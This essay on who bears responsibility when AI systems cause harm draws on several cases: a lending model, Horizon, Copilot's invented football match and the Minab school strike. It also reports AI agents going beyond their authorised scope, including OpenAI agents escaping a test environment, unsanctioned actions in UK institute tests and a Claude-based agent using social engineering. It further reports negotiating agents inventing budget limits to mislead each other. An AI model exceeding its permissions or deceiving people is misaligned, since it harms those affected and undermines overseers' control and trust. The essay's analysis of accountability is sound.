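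Nguyen and colleagues are also right to worry about how companies frame inquiries. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, the test and what the agents did. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation. As a result, outsiders have examined the agents' behaviour in detail, but most of what the public knows about the managers' decisions comes from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent inquiries that go further and trace misbehaviour to particular training runs.

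Accusing OpenAI of blaming only the agents would be unfair, though. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and OpenAI's own summary lists weaknesses in how staff escalated warnings. The scapegoat claim applies more clearly to anyone who cites the agents' behaviour but leaves out the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. But OpenAI identifies the people who made those decisions only by role, such as "on-call response staff", so an investigator would still have to find out who they were.

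### An unintended action and a negligent company

An agent can go beyond its instructions and the company can also have been careless, though people often argue as if only one could be true. Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and it doesn't require anyone to want the harm.

Suppose a landlord hears twice that the safety valve on a boiler is sticking. He has the valve adjusted, relights the boiler and leaves nobody to watch it, and it bursts. The complaint against him is that he relit the boiler after two warnings, and he can't answer it by pointing out that he didn't want the boiler to burst or that it wasn't supposed to.

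Evidence that an agent repeatedly ignored its limits can strengthen the case against the company. If OpenAI's agents had never left their test environment before July, the company could more easily have said that the breach surprised it. Each earlier episode that staff knew about weakens that claim. The company's best defence would be that it responded sensibly to each warning, not that the agents acted on their own.

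Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on the standard of comparison. DT Next reports that Anthropic and Meta also had hacking incidents involving their models, and noticed them only after OpenAI's became public. Compared with other AI developers, then, OpenAI may not look unusual. Marcus compares it with normal practice in cybersecurity and finds its monitoring too weak. His comparison seems fairer, since OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and a whole industry can be careless. Several American authorities, including the FTC, are investigating.

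An agent could also do something that a careful company had forbidden and had no reason to expect. The company's managers would then have a good answer to all four questions, and it would be much harder to say who is morally responsible.

### What developers can now foresee

That defence is becoming less plausible as evidence from other tests accumulates. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8 per cent of runs, though the sample is small and the true rate could plausibly be between 5 and 14 per cent. The count doesn't show how serious each action was, so an investigator should ask what the agents did before drawing conclusions from the rate.

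The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes another case from testing that the UK institute had permitted. An agent based on Anthropic's model Claude used social engineering (manipulating people to gain access or information). As with the Hugging Face breach, nobody had specifically authorised the action.

OpenAI appears to have acted on a warning of this kind in September. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In that case, managers used their power to stop a system before it reached customers. If OpenAI later releases the model and it exceeds a customer's instructions, the company could not easily call the behaviour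 unforeseeable. An investigator should then ask for the September test results, what OpenAI changed afterwards and who approved the release.

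## Deciding who is responsible for an outcome nobody intended

The people who made a system are not necessarily to blame for what it does. Moral responsibility also requires control, including the freedom to act otherwise, and knowledge of what might happen. If nobody had both control and knowledge, there is a responsibility gap, and an organisation that says nobody was to blame is telling the truth.

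How much a person should have known depends partly on when they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who, as an experiment, released an early computer worm (a program that copies itself). It spread much faster than he expected. Hardly anyone would now accept the excuse that he didn't foresee this, but it was more plausible when worms were new.

### A lending model that learned a harmful rule

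Suppose a lender uses a model to score applications for small loans. The model reads applicants' bank statements and updates itself every week from the latest repayments. The lender tested it before launch, and every month staff compare approval rates by sex, age and ethnic group. In January an update picks up a chance pattern in the repayments, and the model starts giving lower scores to people who often pay for hospital parking. By June it has refused 400 people who would have repaid, most of them parents of sick children or people caring for a relative.

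In one version of the case, nobody notices the problem until June, and the lender switches the model off the same day. In another, a complaints analyst writes to the head of lending on 1 March. She lists 30 refused applicants who had all paid for hospital parking, and warns that the model seems to be penalising carers. He reads her report but leaves the model running, because switching it off would delay other loans. The model makes 150 of the 400 refusals before the report and 250 after it.

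Nobody at the lender wanted to refuse carers in either version.

### Matthias's argument for a gap

The philosopher Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that cases like the first version would become common. His argument has five steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control over the machine.
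2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. An operator who follows the manual accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the manual.
3. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does in that situation.
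5. Society will go on using such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

He concludes that a growing number of harms will have no responsible human. One of his examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so she misses an important meeting. The lift isn't faulty, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

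The weakest step is from the third premise to the fourth. Matthias considers the reply that manufacturers can predict such a machine's errors statistically, but dismisses it because a statistic doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will work. But a person can know they are taking a risk without knowing whether a particular lift will work. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning of the dangers.

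The fifth premise is also doubtful for lending. A lift may need to adapt within days when a conference fills one floor, but a lender can hold back each update until staff have tested it. Somebody at the lender chose to let the model update itself every week.

### Blame for taking a risk

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper on AI and legal intent, focuses on the decision to put a system into use rather than the moment of harm. It starts from recklessness, which the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Negligence doesn't require awareness of the risk.

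Someone can reasonably be held responsible if the risk they knew about was specific enough to suggest a precaution, and that precaution would probably have worked. Knowing only that models sometimes go wrong should not be enough, because everyone who uses one would then be to blame for all the harm it does. But hardly anyone would ever be to blame if they had to have foreseen the exact rule.

Suppose the lender refused 8,000 people between January and June, including the 400. A random sample of 100 refusals would have contained about five of the wrongful ones. Reviewers who read those applicants' bank statements would have had a fair chance of noticing the parking payments, so a lender that never sampled its refusals was probably careless. If the lender did sample them and competent reviewers missed the pattern, it is hard to say what else the lender should have done.

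Gervais and Nay explain that courts can treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as equivalent to having it, a doctrine called wilful blindness. If the head of lending suspected a problem in February and told the analyst not to look into it, he couldn't later defend himself by saying he never saw a report.

### Is there really a gap?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. The philosopher John Danaher summarises Tigard's reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace responsibility to humans, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fit target for blame, there is still no gap, because the demand for someone to blame was mistaken.

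Tigard may be right that "gap" is a misleading word. Matthias himself describes an ordinary accident in which a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. But changing the word doesn't affect the scapegoat claim, because nobody has escaped blame, whether it is missing or was never due.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that both sides define the problem too narrowly. They distinguish four gaps:

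- In a culpability gap, nobody is blameworthy for the harm, because the people involved have a legitimate excuse.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own decisions to one another. A loan officer who can't tell an applicant why the lender refused her is an example.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, perhaps because private data analysts now do the work that officials used to do.
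- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design or use a system are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

These gaps can occur separately. In the version without a warning, perhaps nobody at the lender is culpable, but staff can still find out in June what happened and explain it to the people they refused. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that the problem of many hands can create culpability gaps in organisations even without a machine that learns.

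They worry that people who can easily avoid blame will take less care, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated. Citing earlier work by Danaher, they add that people who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may look for a scapegoat. A true gap can therefore harm an innocent employee. The lender's customers might demand that it fire the data scientist who installed the weekly updates, even if she had done everything a careful person would do.

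### Why some gaps may be welcome

Danaher argues that we should sometimes accept a responsibility gap. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which two moral obligations conflict and any decision leaves one unmet. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, may face such a choice.

He describes three ways of coping with a tragic choice. People can persuade themselves that it isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the psychological consequences. Handing it to a machine may do less psychological and moral harm than the usual ways of delegating, but we get that benefit only if we accept that nobody is fully responsible for the result. He does not think all responsibility gaps are good, and he accepts that some systems make tragic choices harder to bear.

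A lender might face a tragic choice if it had money for only one more loan and two applicants in equally desperate need. Refusing carers who would have repaid is different because the refusals didn't settle a conflict between obligations. Danaher's argument for welcoming a responsibility gap in tragic choices therefore doesn't apply to the lender here.

His view could also be abused. A manager could call a choice tragic to avoid defending it, and if he then attributed the result to a neutral system, he would be laundering his agency.

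### Responsibility that comes with a role

A person can be accountable for something without being to blame for it, like the director of the benefits agency. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) attributes this view to Nissenbaum and gives examples of harm caused by a person's subordinate, pet or technological artefact. According to Danaher, the philosopher Sven Nyholm similarly compares people who direct machines to people who supervise other people. A supervisor can be responsible for work that somebody else carried out.

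On this view, the head of lending took on a duty to answer for the model when he accepted the job. In June he has to explain all 400 refusals and arrange for staff to reconsider them, even if he couldn't have known about the parking rule. This closes part of the gap without blaming anyone who wasn't at fault. But if he had no warning, a board that fired him would be confusing his duty to answer with guilt.

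It also matters whom the head of lending answers to. Lechterman cites research on the World Bank, which was very accountable to the governments that authorise it but not to the people its decisions affected. The head of lending could likewise report fully to his board without telling the carers anything.

### Can the company itself be responsible?

American courts convict corporations of crimes even though corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay explain that judges do this by combining what several employees knew, or by treating one employee's state of mind as the company's.

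Adding together what different employees knew could matter if no one at the lender knew enough alone to see the problem. Suppose the analyst knew that refused applicants often paid for hospital parking, and a data scientist knew that the model had begun to give parking payments a large weight. If neither knew the other's fact, each might have an excuse, but the lender as a whole had the information it needed and could fairly be blamed for keeping the two facts apart. In the version without a warning, employees had no such knowledge to combine, so this method doesn't show that the lender was at fault.

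If a company can be responsible without a mind, perhaps an AI system can be too. According to Danaher, the philosopher Christian List has argued that it may be plausible to treat some AI systems like group agents, such as companies. Gervais and Nay reject this, partly because, they argue, nobody can punish an AI system, and they add that the developer or deployer would end up paying anyway. Their reply is convincing for the lending model, because the lender can pay compensation, apologise and change its testing procedures, and the model can't do any of these.

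### Attributing intent without treating the AI as a person

Gervais and Nay also explain how a court could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional while leaving responsibility with people and firms. They regard legal intent as a tool for deciding who bears the consequences of an action, and point out that courts have never needed to know what anyone was actually thinking to use it. In one American contract case, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm claimed he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct reasonably conveyed that he was serious. When software makes a contract that no human reviews, the necessary intent comes from the decision to use the software for that purpose.

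They separate three questions:

1. Status: is the system a legal person with rights and duties? Gervais and Nay say it should not be.
2. Attribution: whose conduct should a court count the system's actions as? In the lending case the answer would be the lender's, much as an employer answers for work that an employee does within the job.
3. Governance: which rules on liability, regulation and insurance should control the risk and compensate the victims?

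Gervais and Nay write that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Critics might reply that this makes the system a person under another name. They answer that attribution gives the system no right to own property or sue, and that a finding for one legal purpose doesn't carry over to others. For example, a court could order a lender to pay compensation without finding that anyone had a guilty mind, so its ruling wouldn't settle whether anyone had escaped blame.

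To decide whether to treat an AI system's behaviour as intentional for a particular purpose, they would consider five factors: how far the system acted on its own initiative, whether it persisted towards a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard it is to explain, and where people used it. Some of these apply to the lending model. Nobody programmed it to use parking payments, the rule was hard to see, and finance is one of the fields they consider high-risk. But the model only scored applications, so there is little sign that it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles or that applicants came to trust it.

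Their own evidence on persistence concerns AI agents. In 50 trials, an agent had to build server software while dealing with deliberately introduced faults, such as missing files and blocked permissions. It sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. With only 50 trials, the true rate of switching could be as high as about 6 per cent. In 100 simulated negotiations, agents also regularly misled each other, for example by inventing budget limits that weren't in their instructions. A company that knows of these results can't easily claim to be surprised when its negotiating agent bluffs, but the results are weak evidence about a model that scores loans.

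Lawyers have not settled on this approach. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems cannot be agents under the common law, and a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker on Mondaq notes that the five factors are not yet part of a recognised legal test. Attribution also depends on knowing whose system acted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that human negligence cannot be assessed until the system is linked to the person who sent it. Making that link is simple for a lender's own model, but may be hard when one agent has started several others.

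### Where the verdicts differ

None of these writers discusses the lending case, so the table applies their arguments to it.

| Position | No warning before June | Warning ignored on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | Nobody is responsible for the 400 refusals | The head of lending is responsible for the last 250, because he knew of the problem and could have stopped it |
| Blame for taking a risk | Managers are to blame only if they neglected a precaution that would probably have worked | The head was at least reckless about the last 250 |
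| Tigard | Either some human is responsible, or the demand for a culprit is mistaken | The last 250 trace back to the head |
| Santoni de Sio and Mecacci | Perhaps nobody is culpable, but staff still owe an explanation | The head is culpable for the last 250, and staff owe an explanation for all 400 |
| Danaher | There may be a gap, but not one to welcome | There is no gap for the last 250 |
| Responsibility from a role | The head must answer for all 400 without necessarily being to blame | He must answer for all 400 and is to blame for the last 250 |
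| The company as such | The lender must put things right, but there may be no fault to attribute to it | The head's knowledge counts as the lender's |
| Gervais and Nay | A court could attribute the refusals to the lender for some purposes | The same, with evidence of recklessness after 1 March |

All the positions imply that a human was responsible for the last 250 refusals. They differ on the 400 in the version without a warning, and on the 150 that came before the analyst's report. The head of lending can't be blamed for refusals that happened before he read the report, unless he had already neglected a reasonable precaution. Part of the remaining disagreement is about which kind of responsibility is meant. Matthias asks whom it is fair to blame, but someone can have a duty because of their role without being to blame.

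Blaming the system therefore does not always let a guilty person off, contrary to the broad scapegoat claim, because sometimes nobody was responsible. If the lender took sensible precautions and had no warning, its statement that the model learned a rule nobody knew about accurately describes what happened.

People do wrongly shift responsibility onto a system when they blame it for harm that they knew about, chose not to find out about or should have prevented. They also do so when they use the system as an excuse for not explaining the harm or putting it right, which can happen even when nobody was to blame for the harm. In June the lender may truthfully tell a carer that nobody chose the parking rule, but it still owes her an explanation and a new decision on her loan. An investigator should accept that nobody was to blame only after the lender has shown what precautions it took, because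 the lender holds the test results and the saved versions of the model.

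## Finding where the blame has been moved

A lender that had ignored a warning could also claim that nobody knew about its model's rule. To test such a claim, an investigator has to compare what the organisation says about the harm with what its people did. The comparison may show that the organisation blamed software that played little part, or that it trusted faulty software and blamed a person.

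### Signs to look for

The grammar of an official statement is often the first clue. In "the system refused the application", the software is the subject and no people are mentioned. An investigator can rewrite the sentence with people in it, for example "the head of benefits set the income limit, and a clerk's typing error put the tenant above it". If the agency can't or won't supply the names, the investigator knows what to ask for next. "Human error" needs to be rewritten in the same way, since it doesn't identify anyone either.

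A changing explanation is another sign that blame has been moved, though honest organisations also revise their accounts as they learn more. Revisions are more suspicious if each comes just after outsiders have disproved the last explanation, or if each moves the fault further from the person speaking. Investigators should keep a dated list of the explanations and note what was public by each date.

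A supplier and the agency that bought its product may blame each other. The supplier says the agency provided the data, and the agency says it relied on the supplier's product. Both statements can be true, and responsibility then depends mainly on who had the duty to check the data. The contract should specify this, but training material and emails may show that staff believed something different.

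The last sign is that an organisation disciplines only the most junior person involved. An investigator can compare the people it disciplined with the people who made the important decisions. If the benefits agency dismissed the clerk who mistyped the tenant's earnings but took no action against the managers who left a faulty model running, the two groups differ. A junior employee may still be at fault, for instance if he ignored a clear instruction, so the mismatch is only a reason to look further.

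### Job cuts attributed to AI

Companies have an incentive to attribute redundancies to AI because the explanation can make them look good. Falling sales or past over-hiring would reflect badly on managers, but investors may see replacing staff with AI as a sign that the company is modern and efficient.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that counts announced job cuts, found that employers cited AI for about 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts announced in the United States in 2025, or about 4.5 per cent. The firm records the reasons employers give and doesn't verify them, so its count includes cuts that companies attributed to AI without good grounds, and leaves out any where companies replaced staff with AI but didn't say so.

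In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. The dispute was fairly easy to resolve because it was about the number of calls, which others could check.

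Amazon changed its explanation for cutting about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025. When the company announced the cuts, its head of human resources described AI as the most transformative technology since the internet. On an earnings call later that week, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the cuts were driven by culture, not really by finances or, for the moment, by AI. In June he had told staff that AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. His statements are consistent if he was removing layers of management in October and expected AI to replace people later, but in that case AI was not the reason for the October cuts.

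Employers may also be more cautious on official forms than in public statements. Since March 2025 New York State has asked companies that give notice of mass redundancies whether technological innovation or automation contributed. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 companies, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box. This is good evidence that companies were reluctant to formally attribute redundancies to technology, although some may have read the question narrowly.

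In January 2026 the consultancy Oxford Economics argued that some firms were presenting ordinary redundancies as the result of AI. It pointed out that output per worker should have been growing faster if machines were taking over the work. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed much faster since the release of ChatGPT than during earlier waves of technology. Neither finding rules out that particular companies replaced workers with AI, because a few thousand lost jobs would hardly show in national figures.

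There is also evidence on the other side. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that it had cut its customer-support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because AI agents were handling many of the conversations. He named the task the software had taken over, which makes his claim more credible than a general reference to efficiency. But Salesforce sells those agents, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

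In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 working paper, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those jobs had fallen by 13 per cent relative to workers of the same age in less exposed jobs. The comparison allowed for events affecting a whole company, such as a fall in sales, so a general downturn is an unlikely explanation. This suggests that AI was already affecting employment, but it can't confirm why a particular company made a worker redundant.

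Two explanations can also be true at once. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees, and said AI tools had made a smaller company possible. Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, so it may have hired too many since then. An investigator could ask which tasks the tools had taken over before the announcement, and whether the company later advertised the same jobs or moved them abroad.

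Even when AI has replaced people's work, managers still choose whether to cut jobs. A bank whose voice bot really did take 2,000 calls a week could cut 45 jobs or keep the staff and shorten callers' waits.

### The football match that never happened

The chief constable of West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, initially told Parliament that the force hadn't used AI, rather than blaming it.

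In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, acting on police advice, barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The police evidence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and another English club, West Ham. Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, notes in *A New Year’s resolution for AI* that the clubs had never played that match, though the evidence gave a date and a final score.

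The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee three explanations for the mistake. In December he attributed it to social media scraping. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. In a letter dated 12 January he apologised and wrote that the false result had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He said he had learned this only a few days earlier.

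On this evidence, the letter was probably a correction rather than an attempt to shift blame. Copilot does seem to have invented the match, and admitting it made Guildford's position worse, because it showed he had given Parliament a false assurance. The force did not leave a junior officer to take all the blame. Guildford announced his retirement on 16 January, after the Home Secretary said she no longer had confidence in him.

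Still, "Copilot invented the match" explains only where the false sentence came from. Somebody copied it into an intelligence document, and nobody looked up the fixture, which would have taken a minute. Guildford also told a parliamentary committee that the force did not use AI, without first establishing how his staff had prepared the evidence.

Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, reviewed the force's evidence and found other inaccuracies besides the invented match. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's work, with officers looking for material to support a ban they already favoured. An officer doing that is less likely to question a convenient result, whether it came from Copilot or a search engine, so banning Copilot alone would not have addressed the bias.

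Sampson worried more that the police might appear to have tried to blame a machine than about whether they had done so. He argues that a force must take responsibility for the flaws in any system it builds or buys. His example is a police database that could not delete images in bulk. The police had accepted that design, so they could not fairly use it as an excuse for unlawfully keeping millions of images.

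### Horizon: trusting the computer and blaming people

For years the UK Post Office insisted that its computer system, Horizon, was right and that the people using it were dishonest. Horizon was accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office began installing it in branches in 1999.

Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should have. If the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, counted less, the Post Office demanded the difference and sometimes prosecuted. Bugs in the software had created many of these shortfalls, so subpostmasters could not explain them. They still had to declare that their accounts were correct before they could begin a new accounting period. Some made this declaration while they searched for the missing money, and prosecutors then used it as evidence to charge them with false accounting.

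Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025, he estimated that courts had convicted about 1,000 people using evidence from Horizon, and that about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. He reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result, though he could not make a definite finding about the cause of every death. At least 59 others had contemplated suicide.

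Williams also found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors. The Post Office still maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. Fujitsu also knew about the problems. Its European head, Paul Patterson, told the inquiry in 2024 that all the parties had known of bugs from the start.

The law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the error logs, and a subpostmaster who didn't know which bugs existed could hardly ask for the right logs. Many subpostmasters have said that staff on the Post Office's helpline told them nobody else was having such problems. An investigator should therefore count complaints from all of a system's users before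 accepting that one of them is to blame.

Much of the Post Office's case rested on Horizon's general reliability, which is the wrong measure. Suppose software handles 10 million transactions a week and processes 99.9999 per cent of them correctly, but creates a false shortfall in the rest. That makes 10 false shortfalls a week, or 520 a year. If dishonest staff cause another 100 a year, the software causes 520 of the 620 shortfalls, or 84 per cent. A prosecutor could state the software's reliability accurately and still be wrong about most of the people accused.

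In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon's bugs could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. In 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions at once. The subpostmasters were moral crumple zones in Elish's sense, and the system's owner also held the evidence that would have cleared them.

### The school in Minab

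On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the death toll vary. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. People have since blamed Iran, an AI model, a targeting system, intelligence analysts and the Pentagon's leaders.

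President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike on the school, while the Pentagon said it was investigating, according to AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026). When reporters asked him about evidence that the weapon was a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, he claimed another country could have fired it, TIME (2026) reported. According to Zee News, Iran has no Tomahawks, and the official US position changed over time. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with American forces. In June Trump said nobody had deliberately targeted the school.

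#### Blaming Claude and Maven

Others suspected AI within days. Centcom was using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence and helps officers plan strikes. Maven incorporated Anthropic's model Claude. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Claude helped rank targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Claude was already in the news because Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

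On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a human had verified the target. These were the right questions because they allowed for the possibility that both the AI and the human check had failed.

Some accounts immediately blamed AI. The OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that an American military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the error. An AI system wrote the entry, and a notice on the page warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official views. The page also classifies the event as a hazard, meaning a risk that has not yet caused harm, and says that no direct harm has occurred. Because the entry contradicts itself about whether anyone was hurt, it is not evidence of what Claude did.

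#### "Humans, not AI"

In early March, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* had already reported another explanation from an analyst, who said that American planners might not have updated their list of targets. The images showed that the school was walled off from a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) found that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and had an outdoor play area by 2017.

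American officials soon gave a similar account. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes a New York Times report of 11 March in which officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and called it "human error in wartime". A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They blamed the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

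His article is weaker evidence than its headline suggests. Much of it describes how the military normally handles such a target, including what reviewers "would have" done in the two days before a strike. It doesn't show that anyone followed those steps in Minab, and Albergotti says it is unclear whether anyone requested a computer check of the images. Even if better use of AI could have caught the mistake, staff may still have trusted AI to catch it.

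Klare's article shows how unsettled the facts were in May. Klare writes that AI's role in the strike was unclear, but also that, according to Centcom's preliminary assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

#### The September account

In September Bloomberg published a fuller account, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources were officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously about a report the Pentagon had not released. They described smaller failures that added up.

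The earliest failure was in the data. By 2019, seven years before the strike, an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore remained classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and staff entered it into Maven with that label. If this is right, the claim that "analysts missed the school" is unfair to at least one analyst.

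Speed made the mistake harder to catch. The administration demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes. The officials also said that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not explain where that expectation came from.

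People did review the target. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings, reports that confidence in the military classification stayed high from one stage to the next. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders could all examine the same wrong record and approve it in good faith. Another reviewer would have made little difference without a separate source of information.

Specialists in preventing civilian harm, whose work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, might have supplied one. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such teams across the Pentagon by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody on that team reviewed the site, which the officials attributed partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such a review was routine but not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have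 exposed the mistake.

A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

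That difference may explain how nobody checked the intelligence. Palantir could say that checking it was the government's job, while some government staff thought Maven was doing it. After the strike, according to a person familiar with the matter, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. This suggests that an automatic check was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that Palantir had failed in a duty, since companies often improve products after an accident.

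The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), a legal analysis from March, states that such targeting systems already let users choose their datasets and flag the age of the data. If Maven had such a function in February, an investigator should ask who configured it and whether it was switched on. If it didn't, they should ask who had told Centcom's staff what Maven checked. Training slides and the software's settings on the day of the strike would be better evidence than either side's recollection.

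#### The UN finding

On 17 September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and that it was a war crime. According to Reuters' *UN mission cites possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was military went beyond negligence. It said American forces knew they ran a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly. The Pentagon declined to comment, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports.

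The mission can investigate but not convict, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The mission's reasoning doesn't depend on how much Maven contributed. Forces have a duty to verify a target whatever tools they use, and the Asser Institute argues that giving an AI system outdated data would itself breach the duty to take precautions. On that view, Maven's involvement would not excuse the people who relied on it.

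#### What is established

| Claim | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Weapon fragments, the UN mission, Cooper's statement in May | Strong, though the United States has not formally accepted responsibility |
| The building had been separate from the base for years | Satellite images that outsiders have examined | Established |
| The targeting database was out of date | The UN mission, and anonymous officials speaking to several news outlets | Strong, but the records are unpublished |
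| An analyst had recorded changes by 2019 | Anonymous officials | Unconfirmed |
| Staff entered the site into Maven and some relied on it to catch errors | Anonymous officials | Plausible but unconfirmed; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site | Anonymous officials | Unconfirmed |
| Claude chose the school | Early speculation | Unsupported |

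The anonymous officials deserve some weight because they took part in the investigation and described failures by their own institution. But they said they could share only limited information, and they may have had reasons to stress some failures over others. An official who opposed the staff cuts, for example, might have emphasized them more.

Retelling can also make an anonymous account look like an official position. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists several causes, but its headline mentions only AI and attributes the accusation to the Pentagon, which had published no findings.

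#### Why neither label was enough

"AI error" was an incomplete explanation for the attack on the school because it blamed the software for a database that people had failed to correct. The wrong classification was years older than the campaign, and people set the pace, approved the target and fired the missiles. No public evidence shows that an AI system decided to attack a school.

"Human error" was an incomplete explanation. It left out Maven, although the September account suggests that the software affected how quickly people worked and what they thought they no longer needed to check. It also left out most of the people involved. In March the phrase pointed towards analysts and outdated maps. By September the list of relevant choices included the order for a very large first strike, the cuts to the civilian-harm teams and the decision to exclude the remaining specialist from planning.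 People far more senior than an analyst made those choices deliberately, even if nobody intended to hit a school.

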